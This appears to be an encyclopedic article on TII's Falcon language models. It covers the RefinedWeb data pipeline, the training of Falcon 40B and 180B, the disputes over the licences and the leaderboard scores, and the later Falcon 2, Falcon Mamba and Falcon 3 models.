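# The Falcon language models and the UAE's open-weight strategy

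## How Falcon 40B was built from filtered web pages, 2022 to May 2023

Falcon is a family of large language models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. TII is part of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the government body that has overseen the emirate's technology research since May 2020. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi unveils a pioneering global centre* listed seven research fields for the new institute, among them cryptography, quantum research and robotics, but not AI. Work on Falcon began in August 2022, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), TII's main paper on the early models.

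A language model predicts the next token, usually a word or part of one, from the tokens before it. It does this using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers it learns in training. Falcon 40B has 40 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns these numbers by repeatedly predicting the next token in a very large body of text. The early Falcon models are Transformers, the standard design since 2017, which use a component called attention to take all the earlier tokens into account when predicting the next one. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, under whatever licence the maker sets. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate versions. TII released Falcon 40B as an open-weight model in May 2023 and also published some of its training data.

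### The shortage of text

TII's problem was a shortage of training text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a given amount of computing produces the best model when the training text grows in proportion to the model's size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would therefore need 3.5 trillion tokens. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* that this was twice the size of the largest pretraining dataset anyone had demonstrated, and ten times the size of the largest public English datasets.

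Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had that much text, but developers distrusted it. They mixed it with books, technical papers, Wikipedia and forum conversations, which they thought a capable model needed, and often repeated these sources a few times to give them more weight. Ordinary web text made up 60% of GPT-3's training data and only 18% of The Pile, the most popular public collection of hand-picked sources. Each hand-picked source needs its own processing, yields a limited amount of text and may need a licence, so such sources could not supply 3,500 billion tokens. TII bet that the problem with web text was mostly how people cleaned it.

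### From 100 crawled pages to about 12

The result was RefinedWeb, a dataset of about 5 trillion tokens of English. TII and co-authors at the French company LightOn built it from the Common Crawl releases of 2008 to early 2023, using up to 20,000 processor cores. The pipeline runs steps that need little computation early, so the more demanding steps have less data to process.

The pipeline first filters pages by web address alone. It drops every page on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, nearly all of them pornographic, and then checks the remaining addresses against a word list. One unambiguous word rules out a page, while milder words such as "webcam" do so only if at least two occur. TII tested the blocklist on 832 million pages, inspected by hand the domains that matched more than 4,000 times, and removed the blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites it found among them. It also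 blocked Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub, Reddit and the other usual hand-picked sources. This made a later experiment cleaner, since RefinedWeb's results could not be due to pages crawled from Wikipedia itself.

Common Crawl offers a plain-text version of each page, but it includes menus and adverts, so TII instead extracted the main content from the raw HTML with trafilatura, an open-source tool. A small classifier then predicted the language of each document. TII discarded documents whose top language scored below 0.65, which usually contained no natural text. For the English dataset, it also discarded documents in other languages. After this stage, 48 of every 100 crawled documents remained.

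The quality rules come mostly from DeepMind's work on an earlier model, Gopher. They remove documents that repeat too many of their own lines, paragraphs or phrases, and documents with an unusual length or too many symbols per word, which catches spam made of keyword lists. TII added rules that delete lines that are mostly capitals, only digits, a single word or a counter such as "3 likes", and that trim phrases like "items in cart" from short lines. If the flagged words make up more than 5% of a document, TII discards the whole document. After these steps, 23 of the 100 documents remain.

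TII used machine learning only in the language step of its filtering. Other developers trained classifiers to pick out pages that resembled known good text, but Penedo and colleagues worried that such classifiers would introduce biases, for instance by removing too much writing by minorities. Later tests by others showed that avoiding these classifiers had a drawback.

About half of what remains at this point is repetition: licences, boilerplate, spam templates, the same page crawled twice. The pipeline removes near-copies with a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into short overlapping runs of text, turns each run into a number with a hash function, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two documents agree on this smallest number equals their similarity *s*, the share of all their distinct runs that occur in both. TII repeated this with 9,000 hash functions and sorted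 the results into buckets. Two documents count as duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one bucket. With *b* buckets of *r* numbers each, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

The RefinedWeb paper gives its deduplication settings as 20 buckets of 450 hashes, but the two numbers are probably swapped. With the printed settings, a pair of documents would have an even chance of being caught only at about 99% similarity, which hardly fits a method that TII describes as aggressive. With 450 buckets of 20, the chance would be even at about 72% similarity.

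The pipeline then removes exact duplicates. It uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the text in sorted order, to bring identical passages next to each other. It cuts out matches of more than 50 tokens and leaves the rest of the document in place. In a small trial, a model trained on text that was only filtered averaged 43.5 over three tests, compared with 46.6 when MinHash was added, 47.2 with exact deduplication instead, and 47.1 with both. TII kept MinHash because it is easier to run at scale and reduces the amount of text before the heavier exact step. The collection was still too large to deduplicate as a whole, so TII split it into 100 parts, deduplicated each part, and kept a list of the web addresses already used so that later parts would skip them.

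The number of documents that survive is uncertain because the paper's flow diagram counts documents during preparation and tokens afterwards. Its table of removal rates puts the combined loss from filtering and deduplication at 75.4%, so of the original 100 documents, the 48 left after preparation shrink to about 12 documents' worth of text (48 × 0.246 = 11.8). The number of whole documents left may well be lower. RefinedWeb has some 10 billion, and *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing training datasets, puts Common Crawl before 2023 at 200 billion, which would leave only 5 in 100. Pages that the crawler revisited year after year may explain part of the gap.

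### Whether the cleaning worked

TII trained small models in two sizes, and models of the same size differed only in their data. It used 27 billion tokens for each model with 1 billion parameters and 60 billion for each with 3 billion. It scored the models by their average accuracy on six tests of common sense, reading and question answering.

| Training data | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
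| The Pile (web and hand-picked sources) | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 (an older web dataset from Google) | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb, raw text after preparation | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| RefinedWeb, after filtering | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb, complete | 56.2% | 59.8% |

At the 1B size, the complete RefinedWeb dataset beats The Pile by 2.8 points, well above the standard deviation of 0.69 that Almazrouei and colleagues report for these scores. Its lead over C4 is 0.5 points at 1B and 0.2 at 3B, and they call that comparison inconclusive. When TII applied its own filters and deduplication to C4, the 1B score was 56.4%, slightly above RefinedWeb's. The case for RefinedWeb over C4 therefore rests on size. RefinedWeb has 5,000 billion tokens, while C4 has roughly 360 billion, too few for the models TII planned.

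None of the six tests involved programming. TII's researchers expected web-only models to do worse at it, because web crawls contain little code while The Pile deliberately includes it, but they did not test this.

Deduplication was more dependable than filtering. It raised the scores of all four outside datasets that TII tried it on, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, whereas filtering lowered the score of one. After longer training, on 350 billion tokens, a 1B model trained on RefinedWeb still outscored one trained on The Pile, averaging 59.8% against 57.8% on a broader set of tests.

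These results all come from TII's tests of its own dataset. *DataComp-LM* independently compared four public datasets by training 7B models on them with a fixed recipe. RefinedWeb had the highest main benchmark score at 36.9, ahead of RedPajama (35.3), Dolma (35.0) and C4 (34.2), although RedPajama and Dolma both include hand-picked sources.

The same benchmark also shows where TII's position was too strong. Replacing a third of the RefinedWeb text with hand-picked sources such as Wikipedia, books and code raised a 1B model's score by 1.4 points. A simple classifier, trained to prefer pages that resemble instructions and clear explanations, raised a 1B model's score from 27.5 to 30.2 when its developers applied it to their reproduction of RefinedWeb. TII had ruled out this kind of filter. The result also supports TII's larger idea, because mixing in hand-picked sources after the classifier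 was applied lowered the score by 1.2 points.

### What TII released, and what others made of it

TII published a random sample of 600 billion of the 5,000 billion tokens under ODC-By 1.0, a licence that lets anyone use the data if they credit the source. It had no plans to share the rest and did not release the pipeline's software, so anyone who wanted more data had to rebuild the pipeline from the paper's description.

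RefinedWeb's closest descendant, FineWeb, came from the same first author, Guilherme Penedo, by then at Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) kept trafilatura, the address filtering, the 0.65 language threshold and the Gopher rules. They changed the deduplication because copying RefinedWeb's thoroughness failed. They first removed duplicates across 96 Common Crawl releases, but a model trained on the result scored far below one trained on RefinedWeb. When they examined a single release from 2013, the tenth of its text that had survived was worse than the nine tenths removed, with more adverts and incoherent keyword lists. Presumably this happened because good pages recur from crawl to crawl and lose their older copies, while much of the junk appears only once.

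So Hugging Face deduplicated each release separately, using a lighter MinHash (112 hash functions in 14 buckets of 8) and without removing exact duplicate passages. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them performed as well as those trained on RefinedWeb. Extra filters, some from C4 and some new, then made FineWeb better than RefinedWeb. Hugging Face released the full final dataset of 15 trillion tokens and its code, along with a subset that a classifier had picked for educational value. Training on this subset raised a test model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, from 33% to 37%.

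Later work treats the two datasets as a starting point. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) credits RefinedWeb and FineWeb with making web pipelines more systematic, before classifiers came to do much of the selection. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, describes a training mix that is 76% Common Crawl text, filtered with a URL blocklist and heuristic rules and deduplicated in three rounds. Its developers also trained a quality classifier, and they used a reproduction of RefinedWeb, considered high-quality web text in 2023, as examples of ordinary text that the classifier should score low.

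Filtering may even become unnecessary as training compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw Common Crawl with several cleaned versions, including one that followed RefinedWeb's rules and kept 13% of the text. Small models did better on the cleaned text, but models with enough parameters and enough passes over the data did better on the raw text. The paper projects that reaching this point with all of Common Crawl would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Training Falcon 40B took about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, some four million times fewer, so filtering was clearly worthwhile for a developer with TII's budget.

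### Training Falcon 7B and 40B

The training compute figure for Falcon 40B comes from a standard rule of about six operations per parameter per token. Falcon 40B trained on 1,000 billion tokens, so the total is 6 × 40 billion × 1,000 billion, or 2.4 × 10^23 operations. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Dividing the total by this gives 2,780 petaflop-days, which agrees with the 2,800 that TII reports. The same calculation gives 730 petaflop-days for Falcon 7B, which was trained later on 1,500 billion tokens.

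TII trained Falcon 40B on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. Training began in December 2022 and took two months, according to TII's model card, which Microsoft Azure's *tiiuae-falcon-40b* page reproduces. That implies each chip performed roughly 120 trillion useful operations a second, a little under 40% of its rated peak.

Rented cloud machines were cheaper than a dedicated supercomputer, but the links between them were slower, at 50 gigabits a second per chip compared with 200 in the best systems. TII's engineers wrote their own training software, Gigatron, to work around this. It divided each layer of the model among eight chips in the same machine, where connections are fast, and divided the stack of layers into four stages on different machines. One copy of the model therefore took 32 chips, and twelve copies trained on different text at the same time, using all 384 chips. When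 the model's error suddenly jumped, the engineers returned to the last good saved version and skipped a billion tokens. Almazrouei and colleagues mention nine such spikes for the 40B and 180B models.

Web pages made up 84% of the final training text, with 76% from English RefinedWeb and 8% from a version in other European languages (there was no Arabic). Books supplied 6%, online conversations 5%, code 3% and technical texts 2%. The model card instead lists 82% web text and 5% code. According to the paper, the percentages were the same for all three model sizes, so one of the two documents must be slightly wrong.

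TII's experiments gave little reason to add the hand-picked text. In 1B models trained on 30 billion tokens, replacing web text with books, conversations or technical writing never improved scores significantly, and scores fell when books or technical writing made up more than half of the data. TII still made such text 13% of Falcon 40B's training data, without repeating any of it, hoping it would help with uses the tests did not cover.

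Falcon's training data was not very efficient by the standards of a year later. *DataComp-LM* reports a main score of 44.1 for both Falcon 7B and a 7B model trained on 140 billion tokens of classifier-filtered web text, less than a tenth as much as Falcon 7B used. On MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, Falcon 7B scored 27.4% and the other model 38.3%.

Falcon's main departure from the usual Transformer design concerned the cost of running the models. In attention, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query of the newest token with the keys of all the earlier ones, and the values of the closest matches feed into the prediction. It does this many times in parallel, in so-called heads. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them, and this store, the attention cache, grows with the length of the text. Its size in bytes is

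2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2,

where the first 2 stands for keys and values and the last for two bytes per number. Falcon 180B, the larger model that TII had in the works, has 80 layers and 232 heads with 64 numbers each. For a text of 2,048 tokens that makes nearly 10 GB, and every further user of the same machine needs a cache of their own.

In 2019, Noam Shazeer of Google found that all attention heads can share a single set of keys and values with only a small loss in quality. This would cut the 180B model's cache to 40 MB. But when eight chips split each layer, all eight need that set and must either copy it or keep sending it to one another. TII instead gave each chip its own set. Using 8 sets instead of 232 shrinks the 180B model's cache to 335 MB. Falcon 40B's cache shrinks from 4 GB to 250 MB. Falcon 7B, whose layers TII did not split this way, uses a single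 set.

The saving hardly affected performance in TII's trials. A 3B model with eight sets averaged 54.6% on the test questions, compared with 54.4% for the standard design and 52.7% for a single shared set, though it was very slightly worse at predicting text. Other researchers published the same scheme at about the same time and called it grouped-query attention.

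## Licences, rankings and Falcon 180B, May to December 2023

### A royalty licence that lasted six days

TII released Falcon 40B on 25 May 2023. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute launches open source Falcon 40B* described the model as "open source for research and commercial use" and did not mention a fee.

In version 1.0 of its Falcon LLM licence, TII (2023) warned readers that the terms differed from those of other "open source" licences. Anyone who expected to earn revenue directly from Falcon had to apply to TII in writing for permission. TII would then set a royalty, 10% by default, on revenue above $1 million a year. At the default rate, a company that made $3 million from a Falcon product in a year would owe 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. A company that made less than $1 million would owe nothing, but it still needed permission and had to send TII a yearly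 account of its revenue.

The conditions also covered any model trained on Falcon's output. Users without commercial permission had to publish their modified versions under the same licence, and every public statement about such a version had to credit TII.

Someone posted TII's licence on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source. That definition forbids restrictions on business use. TII's licence did not meet it, because businesses had to ask TII for permission first and might have to pay later.

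On 31 May TII replaced the licence with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Companies no longer had to get permission, pay royalties or report their revenue. They could sell a modified Falcon on their own terms if they kept the copyright notices, passed on a copy of the licence and marked the files they had changed. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" and said that it would strengthen the UAE's position as a global AI leader. TII also presented access to its patents as a benefit. The first licence had already granted patent rights in nearly the same words, but commercial users now no longer had to pay for them.

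### First place on the leaderboard

Two days before the licence change, TII announced in *UAE’s Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) that Falcon 40B ranked first on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, ahead of Meta's larger LLaMA 65B. The leaderboard averaged scores on four tests, which Antara News listed in its reprint: ARC (grade-school science questions), HellaSwag (common sense), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and TruthfulQA (whether a model gives truthful answers). The prompts for the first three included 25, 10 and 5 solved examples respectively.

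LLaMA's MMLU score on the leaderboard was far below the one Meta had published. According to Analytics India Magazine, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned the ranking, and another researcher, Yao Fu, then ran the test himself and found LLaMA ahead of Falcon. Hugging Face investigated and found three programs in use that each produced an "MMLU score" from the same questions.

The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as its answer. Stanford's program, HELM, lets the model write whatever it finds most probable, so a model that prefers some other word to all four letters gets no mark. The leaderboard used a third program, the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit group EleutherAI. In its version of January 2023, this compared the probabilities of the full answers, each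 made up of the letter and the text after it. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results of all three:

| MMLU score (%) | Harness, January 2023 | Original program | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 48.8 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 45.7 | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| Falcon 40B | 52.7 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 34.2 | 35.1 | 33.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.8 |

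Falcon 40B beat LLaMA 65B by 3.9 points when scored with the leaderboard's program, but lost by 7.8 points when scored with the original program. With the original program, it also lost to the smaller LLaMA 30B, and Falcon 7B's score fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Users in a Hugging Face discussion, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, blamed a more specific fault in the old Harness code, which they said split questions and answers into tokens in a way that hurt only LLaMA models. One of them calculated that LLaMA 65B would score 63.7 on the leaderboard once this was fixed, higher than the instruction-tuned Falcon 40B.

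Hugging Face moved to an updated Harness that scored MMLU much as the original program did. MMLU made up a quarter of the average, so the original program's figures would raise LLaMA 65B's overall score by 3.7 points and Falcon 40B's by 0.8. Falcon's first place had depended on the faulty measurement. Epoch AI's *Falcon-40B* also supports a lower ranking for Falcon. Epoch, a research group that combines many tests into one score, gives Falcon 40B 91 points, compared with 102 for Meta's February 2023 model.

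Still, a company choosing a model in June 2023 had a good reason to prefer Falcon, because Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial research only.

Scores remained hard to compare after this dispute. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticised developers for still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts. Hugging Face eventually replaced all the leaderboard's tests. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained that models had reached human level on three of the four, and that some newer models showed signs of having been trained on test questions.

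### Training Falcon 180B

TII released its largest model, Falcon 180B, on 6 September 2023. It had 4.5 times as many parameters as Falcon 40B and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text, 3.5 times as many. Training took 43,500 petaflop-days of computing, about 16 times as much as for Falcon 40B. TII again rented chips from Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 A100s. If each chip worked as fast as in Falcon 40B's training, training on the full cluster would have taken about three months.

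TII divided each copy of the model among 64 chips and trained 64 copies at once. Almazrouei and colleagues count 20 bytes per parameter during training: two for the parameter, two for its latest correction, and 16 for the optimiser, the part of the software that works out each update. At that rate, 180 billion parameters need 3,600 GB, which would fill 90 chips of 40 GB each, more than the 64 that held each copy. TII therefore shared the optimiser's 16 bytes among the 64 copies. This left 4 + 16/64 = 4.25 bytes per parameter, or 765 GB per copy, which takes up 20 chips' worth of memory and leaves 44 chips' worth for intermediate results.

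Hardware failures were a constant problem, since one day on 4,096 chips adds up to more than 11 years of use for a single chip. Most failures came from corrupted memory, which the chips did not always report. Amazon supplied a new, anonymous set of machines after every restart, so TII could not keep a list of suspect machines. Instead, its engineers began each run with large test calculations to expose faulty chips.

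### Was it one of the three best models in the world?

Almazrouei and colleagues called Falcon 180B "one of the three best language models in the world", along with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. TII ranked the model just behind GPT-4 and level with PaLM-2 Large in its launch announcement, *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World’s Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023).

The comparison with PaLM-2 Large is the best evidence for the claim. On 16 language tasks, with one solved example per question, Falcon averaged 77.1 and PaLM-2 Large 77.5. Falcon was ahead on eight tasks, level on one and behind on seven. It did much worse on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another (57.6 against 67.9, averaged over its three parts), and on RACE, a set of school reading exams (56.7 against 62.3). TII suspected that the wording of the prompt explained part of the gap on RACE.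 TII left out a few other tasks on Google's list because it had not built them into its test software.

For the OpenAI models and for LLaMA 2, which Meta had released in July, TII took the scores from their developers' papers, except on the coding test, where it followed the set-up of a public leaderboard:

| Test | LLaMA 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Falcon 180B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 87.3 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
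| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | – | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science, options listed) | – | 85.2 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68.9 | 70.0 | 70.6 | 86.5 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 30.5 | 48.1 | 35.4 | 67.0 |

Falcon 180B beats GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on all four language tests, though by only 0.6 points on MMLU. It is well behind on programming. TII had made code 3% of the training text and concluded afterwards that 10–30% would have been possible. The claim to third place holds only if programming is excluded. Supporting it would also require a comparison with Anthropic's Claude, which Almazrouei and colleagues mention as a product but leave out of their results.

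Falcon 180B was a strong model when it came out, but probably not one of the top three. Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B* ranks it sixth of the 23 models Epoch tracked at the time of release. Epoch gives it 107 points, compared with 110 for an open-weight model that Stability AI had published in July. A model with 7 billion parameters, which the French company Mistral AI released three weeks after Falcon 180B, scores 103.

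TII had better grounds for saying that it led the open-weight models that had only been pretrained. KDnuggets' *Fasten Your Seatbelt* (2023) reported Hugging Face leaderboard scores of 68.74 for Falcon 180B and 67.35 for LLaMA 2. But the lead was only 1.4 points, and by TII's own account Falcon 180B used four times as much computing as LLaMA 2.

Some comparisons with LLaMA 2 are also hard to interpret, for the same reason that had undone Falcon 40B's ranking. TII found that listing the possible answers in the prompt raised Falcon 180B's score on ARC-Challenge from 63.7 to 83.5, and on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, from 47.6 to 76.4. The same change lowered Falcon 7B's scores to roughly the level of guessing. For ARC, TII compared the models without listing the answers, and Falcon scored 63.7 to LLaMA 2's 57.4. For OpenBookQA, TII listed the answers and reported 76.4 against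 Meta's published 60.2. It is unclear whether Meta had also listed them, so much of that 16-point lead may come from the prompt. TII disclosed all this and printed its prompts, which few developers did.

A different experiment by TII casts doubt on how much such tests matter to users. TII tuned several versions of Falcon 40B on different instruction datasets, and 15 people rated their answers to 250 prompts without knowing which version had produced them. The raters least liked the answers from the version that scored highest on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. Almazrouei and colleagues acknowledge that they tested Falcon 180B mostly on classic language tasks and had not yet measured its quality as an assistant.

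The model's size was the limitation with the largest practical effect. Falcon 180B was trained on 19 tokens per parameter, close to DeepMind's figure of 20, but that figure ignores the cost of running the model after training. LLaMA 2 70B was trained on 29 tokens per parameter and came close to Falcon 180B's scores with well under half the parameters. TII had ruled out repeating any text, and when training began it did not know how much text RefinedWeb would yield. With hindsight, it recommended 10 to 15 trillion tokens for large models. It also regretted limiting training texts to 2,048 tokens, which is short for long conversations and code.

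### The licence for Falcon 180B

TII went back to writing its own licence for Falcon 180B. The September 2023 licence is royalty-free but adds two kinds of restriction to Apache 2.0.

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibits using the model to break any applicable law, exploit or harm minors or other living beings, spread verifiably false information to harm others, or defame, disparage or harass people. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same rules on the next user. TII may update the policy, and users must comply with the latest version.

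The other kind concerns hosting. A company may build Falcon 180B into its own products, charge for them and run the model on its own or rented machines. It may not offer outsiders direct access to a shared copy through a programming interface, whether to use the model or to fine-tune it, unless TII grants a separate licence. There is no exception for free services. In TII's *Frequently Asked Questions*, TII explains that cloud providers may still rent machines to a customer who runs a private copy. (The drafting was hasty in places: the clause that makes redistributors pass on the hosting rule refers them to section 8, which is about trademarks, when the rule is in section 9.)

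Alek Tarkowski, who works on policy for shared digital resources, argued in Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) that restrictions of either kind put a licence outside the definition of open source. TII's launch announcement called Falcon 180B "open access" and kept "open source" for Falcon 40B. Tarkowski found "open access" confusing too, since the phrase normally refers to academic publishing. Almazrouei and colleagues dropped the distinction in their conclusion, describing Falcon 180B as the best open-source model available and its licence as a permissive open-source one.

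Tarkowski was more sympathetic to the rules on use than to the hosting clause. Other developers had adopted similar rules to share models while managing the risks. A more capable model can also do more damage if misused. The rules give TII legal grounds to act against a company that sells a harmful product based on Falcon, even if the company modified the model.

This particular policy, though, offers little protection. TII cannot see what people do with weights they have downloaded, and a licence will hardly deter someone planning a crime. The first rule only repeats the law, while the ban on disparaging others could catch satire or a harsh review. The policy has no specific rules on cyberattacks or weapons. It mainly burdens law-abiding businesses, because TII can change the rules after they have built on the model. Companies using Falcon 40B under Apache 2.0 did not face this risk. One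 user in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, a discussion on Hugging Face, feared that TII could put a successful company out of business by adding a line to the policy, and considered this worse than the royalties in the May licence.

The hosting clause had more effect in practice, because few users could run the model themselves. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 360 GB. The model card, TII's *falcon-180B*, specifies at least 400 GB of memory and lists about eight 80 GB A100 chips as a suggested setup.

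A shared service would spread the cost of such a machine over many users. Eight of these chips hold 640 GB, which leaves about 280 GB after loading the weights. Each user's attention cache takes 335 MB, so the remaining memory is in principle enough for some 800 full-length texts at once. A small firm that could not pay for a whole machine therefore needed a shared service, the kind for which TII required a separate licence.

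TII did not explain the clause in the model's documentation. Tarkowski noted that Amazon, whose cloud TII had used for training, already offered Falcon 180B to its customers and did not seem bound by the restriction. He suspected that the clause protected this relationship, though the terms of any agreement between Amazon and TII were not public.

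## Smaller models and a new architecture, 2024 to 2026

After Falcon 180B, TII stopped making models that need a whole multi-chip machine. The models it released from May 2024 to January 2026 have at most 34 billion parameters, and most have 11 billion or fewer. TII gave access as its reason in the launch announcement *Falcon 3* (2024), saying that such models can run "on light infrastructures, including laptops". In TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026), Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at TII's AI centre, argued that "the future of high-performing AI won't be defined by size alone" and called efficiency a deliberate priority.

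At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 11B model take 22 GB, which fits on one data-centre chip. A 7B model takes 14 GB. Compressing each weight to four bits reduces that to 3.5 GB, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

### Falcon 2 11B: fewer parameters, more text

TII released Falcon 2 11B in May 2024, along with a variant that also accepts images. The model is a Transformer and differs from Falcon 180B mainly in how much text it was trained on per parameter. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists 5 trillion training tokens for it, or about 450 per parameter, compared with 19 for Falcon 180B. TII was now accepting a higher training cost for a model that is cheaper to run.

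On some tests, Falcon 2 did about as well as models several times its size. Epoch AI's *Falcon 2 11B* gives it 54% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same as Falcon 180B and well above Falcon 40B's 34%. On MMLU, which depends more on remembered facts, it scored 58%, close to Falcon 40B's 57% but far below Falcon 180B's 71%. A model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts.

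Even so, Falcon 2 was an average model when it came out. Epoch ranked it 33rd of the 61 models it tracked at the time, with an overall score of 110, compared with 116 for a model that Meta had released three weeks earlier. (The same page gives Falcon 40B 104 points and Falcon 180B 112. Epoch's separate pages for those models give lower scores, presumably from another version of the index, so only scores from the same page are comparable.)

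### Falcon Mamba 7B: a summary instead of a cache

TII's next model dropped attention altogether, and with it the growing attention cache. A state-space model instead carries a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Here xₜ is the model's numerical representation of the current token, and hₜ₋₁ and hₜ are the states before and after that token. Aₜ sets how much of the old state is kept, Bₜ sets how the new token enters, and Cₜ sets what the model reads out as yₜ, which goes to the next layer.

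In Mamba, the version that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, Aₜ multiplies each number in the state by its own factor between 0 and 1. After 50 more tokens, a token's contribution shrinks to 0.5% if the factor stays at 0.9, but only to 95% if it stays at 0.999. The model computes Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from each token, so it can keep the state almost unchanged when it reads a filler word and make room for new information when it reads a name.

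Almazrouei and colleagues had passed over state-space models in 2023 because nobody had proved them at large scale. TII tried to do so with Falcon Mamba 7B, released in August 2024. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) report in *Falcon Mamba* that they trained it on 5.8 trillion tokens with 256 Nvidia H100 chips. Most of the text came from Falcon 2's training data, without the non-English part.

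Each of the model's 64 layers keeps a state of 8,192 × 16 numbers. The total is 8.4 million numbers, or 17 MB at two bytes each, however long the text is. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a Transformer of similar size, has 32 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers for every token. Its cache grows by 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. The table compares these two models with Falcon-H1 7B, a later TII model that has both a fixed-size state and a growing cache.

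| Memory for one text | 2,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (attention) | 262 MB | 26.2 GB |
| Falcon Mamba 7B (state) | 17 MB | 17 MB |
| Falcon-H1 7B (both) | 159 MB | 9.1 GB |

These figures leave out the weights and some working memory. TII measured the same pattern on one 80 GB chip, where Falcon Mamba generated 130,000 tokens at constant speed and peak memory, while Mistral 7B, a Transformer, slowed down and used steadily more memory. But most software processes a prompt all at once, which takes memory in proportion to the prompt's length, even with a state-space model. Processing the prompt piece by piece avoids this, but Zuo and colleagues noted that existing software needed more work to support it well.

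A fixed-size state weakens exact recall because it adds all the earlier tokens together in the same numbers, and the model cannot reliably separate them again. To retrieve a phone number from 5,000 tokens ago, a Transformer can match the question against the stored keys and fetch the number's own values. A state-space model can answer only if the number survived in the summary, and it had to compress the number before it processed the question. Zuo and colleagues acknowledged that earlier studies had found pure Mamba models weaker at copying text and at learning from examples in the prompt, and that better data might not close the gap. They had also trained Falcon Mamba on texts of at most 8,192 tokens, so the memory figure for 200,000 tokens shows what the hardware can hold but is little evidence of how well the model would understand such a text.

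TII's main claim was that Falcon Mamba beat Transformers such as Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and its own Falcon 2 11B. On Hugging Face's newer leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran itself, Falcon Mamba averaged 15.0, compared with 14.5 for Mistral and 13.8 for both Llama 3.1 and Falcon 2. Scores are low partly because random guessing earns zero on this leaderboard. On the six older tests, Falcon Mamba averaged 64.1 in TII's own run, ahead of Llama 3.1 (62.3) but just behind Falcon 2 (64.3).

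Falcon Mamba's lead over Llama on the newer leaderboard comes from a single test, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows formatting instructions. Falcon Mamba scored 33.4 on it and Llama scored 12.7. Without IFEval, Llama would lead by 14.0 to 11.4. TII had mixed some instruction data into the end of pretraining, which may well explain the difference, since the Llama version in the comparison had only been pretrained. Falcon Mamba did show that a model without attention could come close to good Transformers at this size, which was a real result in 2024, but the evidence that it surpassed them is weak.

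In the last stage of training, roughly the final tenth of the tokens, TII lowered the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the weights, and switched to better data, including part of FineWeb's educational subset. This stage raised the average on the older tests from 57.3 to 64.1 and the arithmetic score from 22 to 53. By then TII had also dropped its 2023 rule against repeating text, and it used scarce material such as mathematics and code several times.

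### Falcon 3: several sizes from one training run

Falcon 3, released on 17 December 2024, went back to the Transformer for its main models. TII pretrained only the 7B model from scratch, on 14 trillion tokens, and derived the other sizes from it. It made the 10B model by duplicating some of the 7B model's layers and training the result further. To make the 1B and 3B models, it cut parts out of the 7B model and trained what was left to imitate a larger model.

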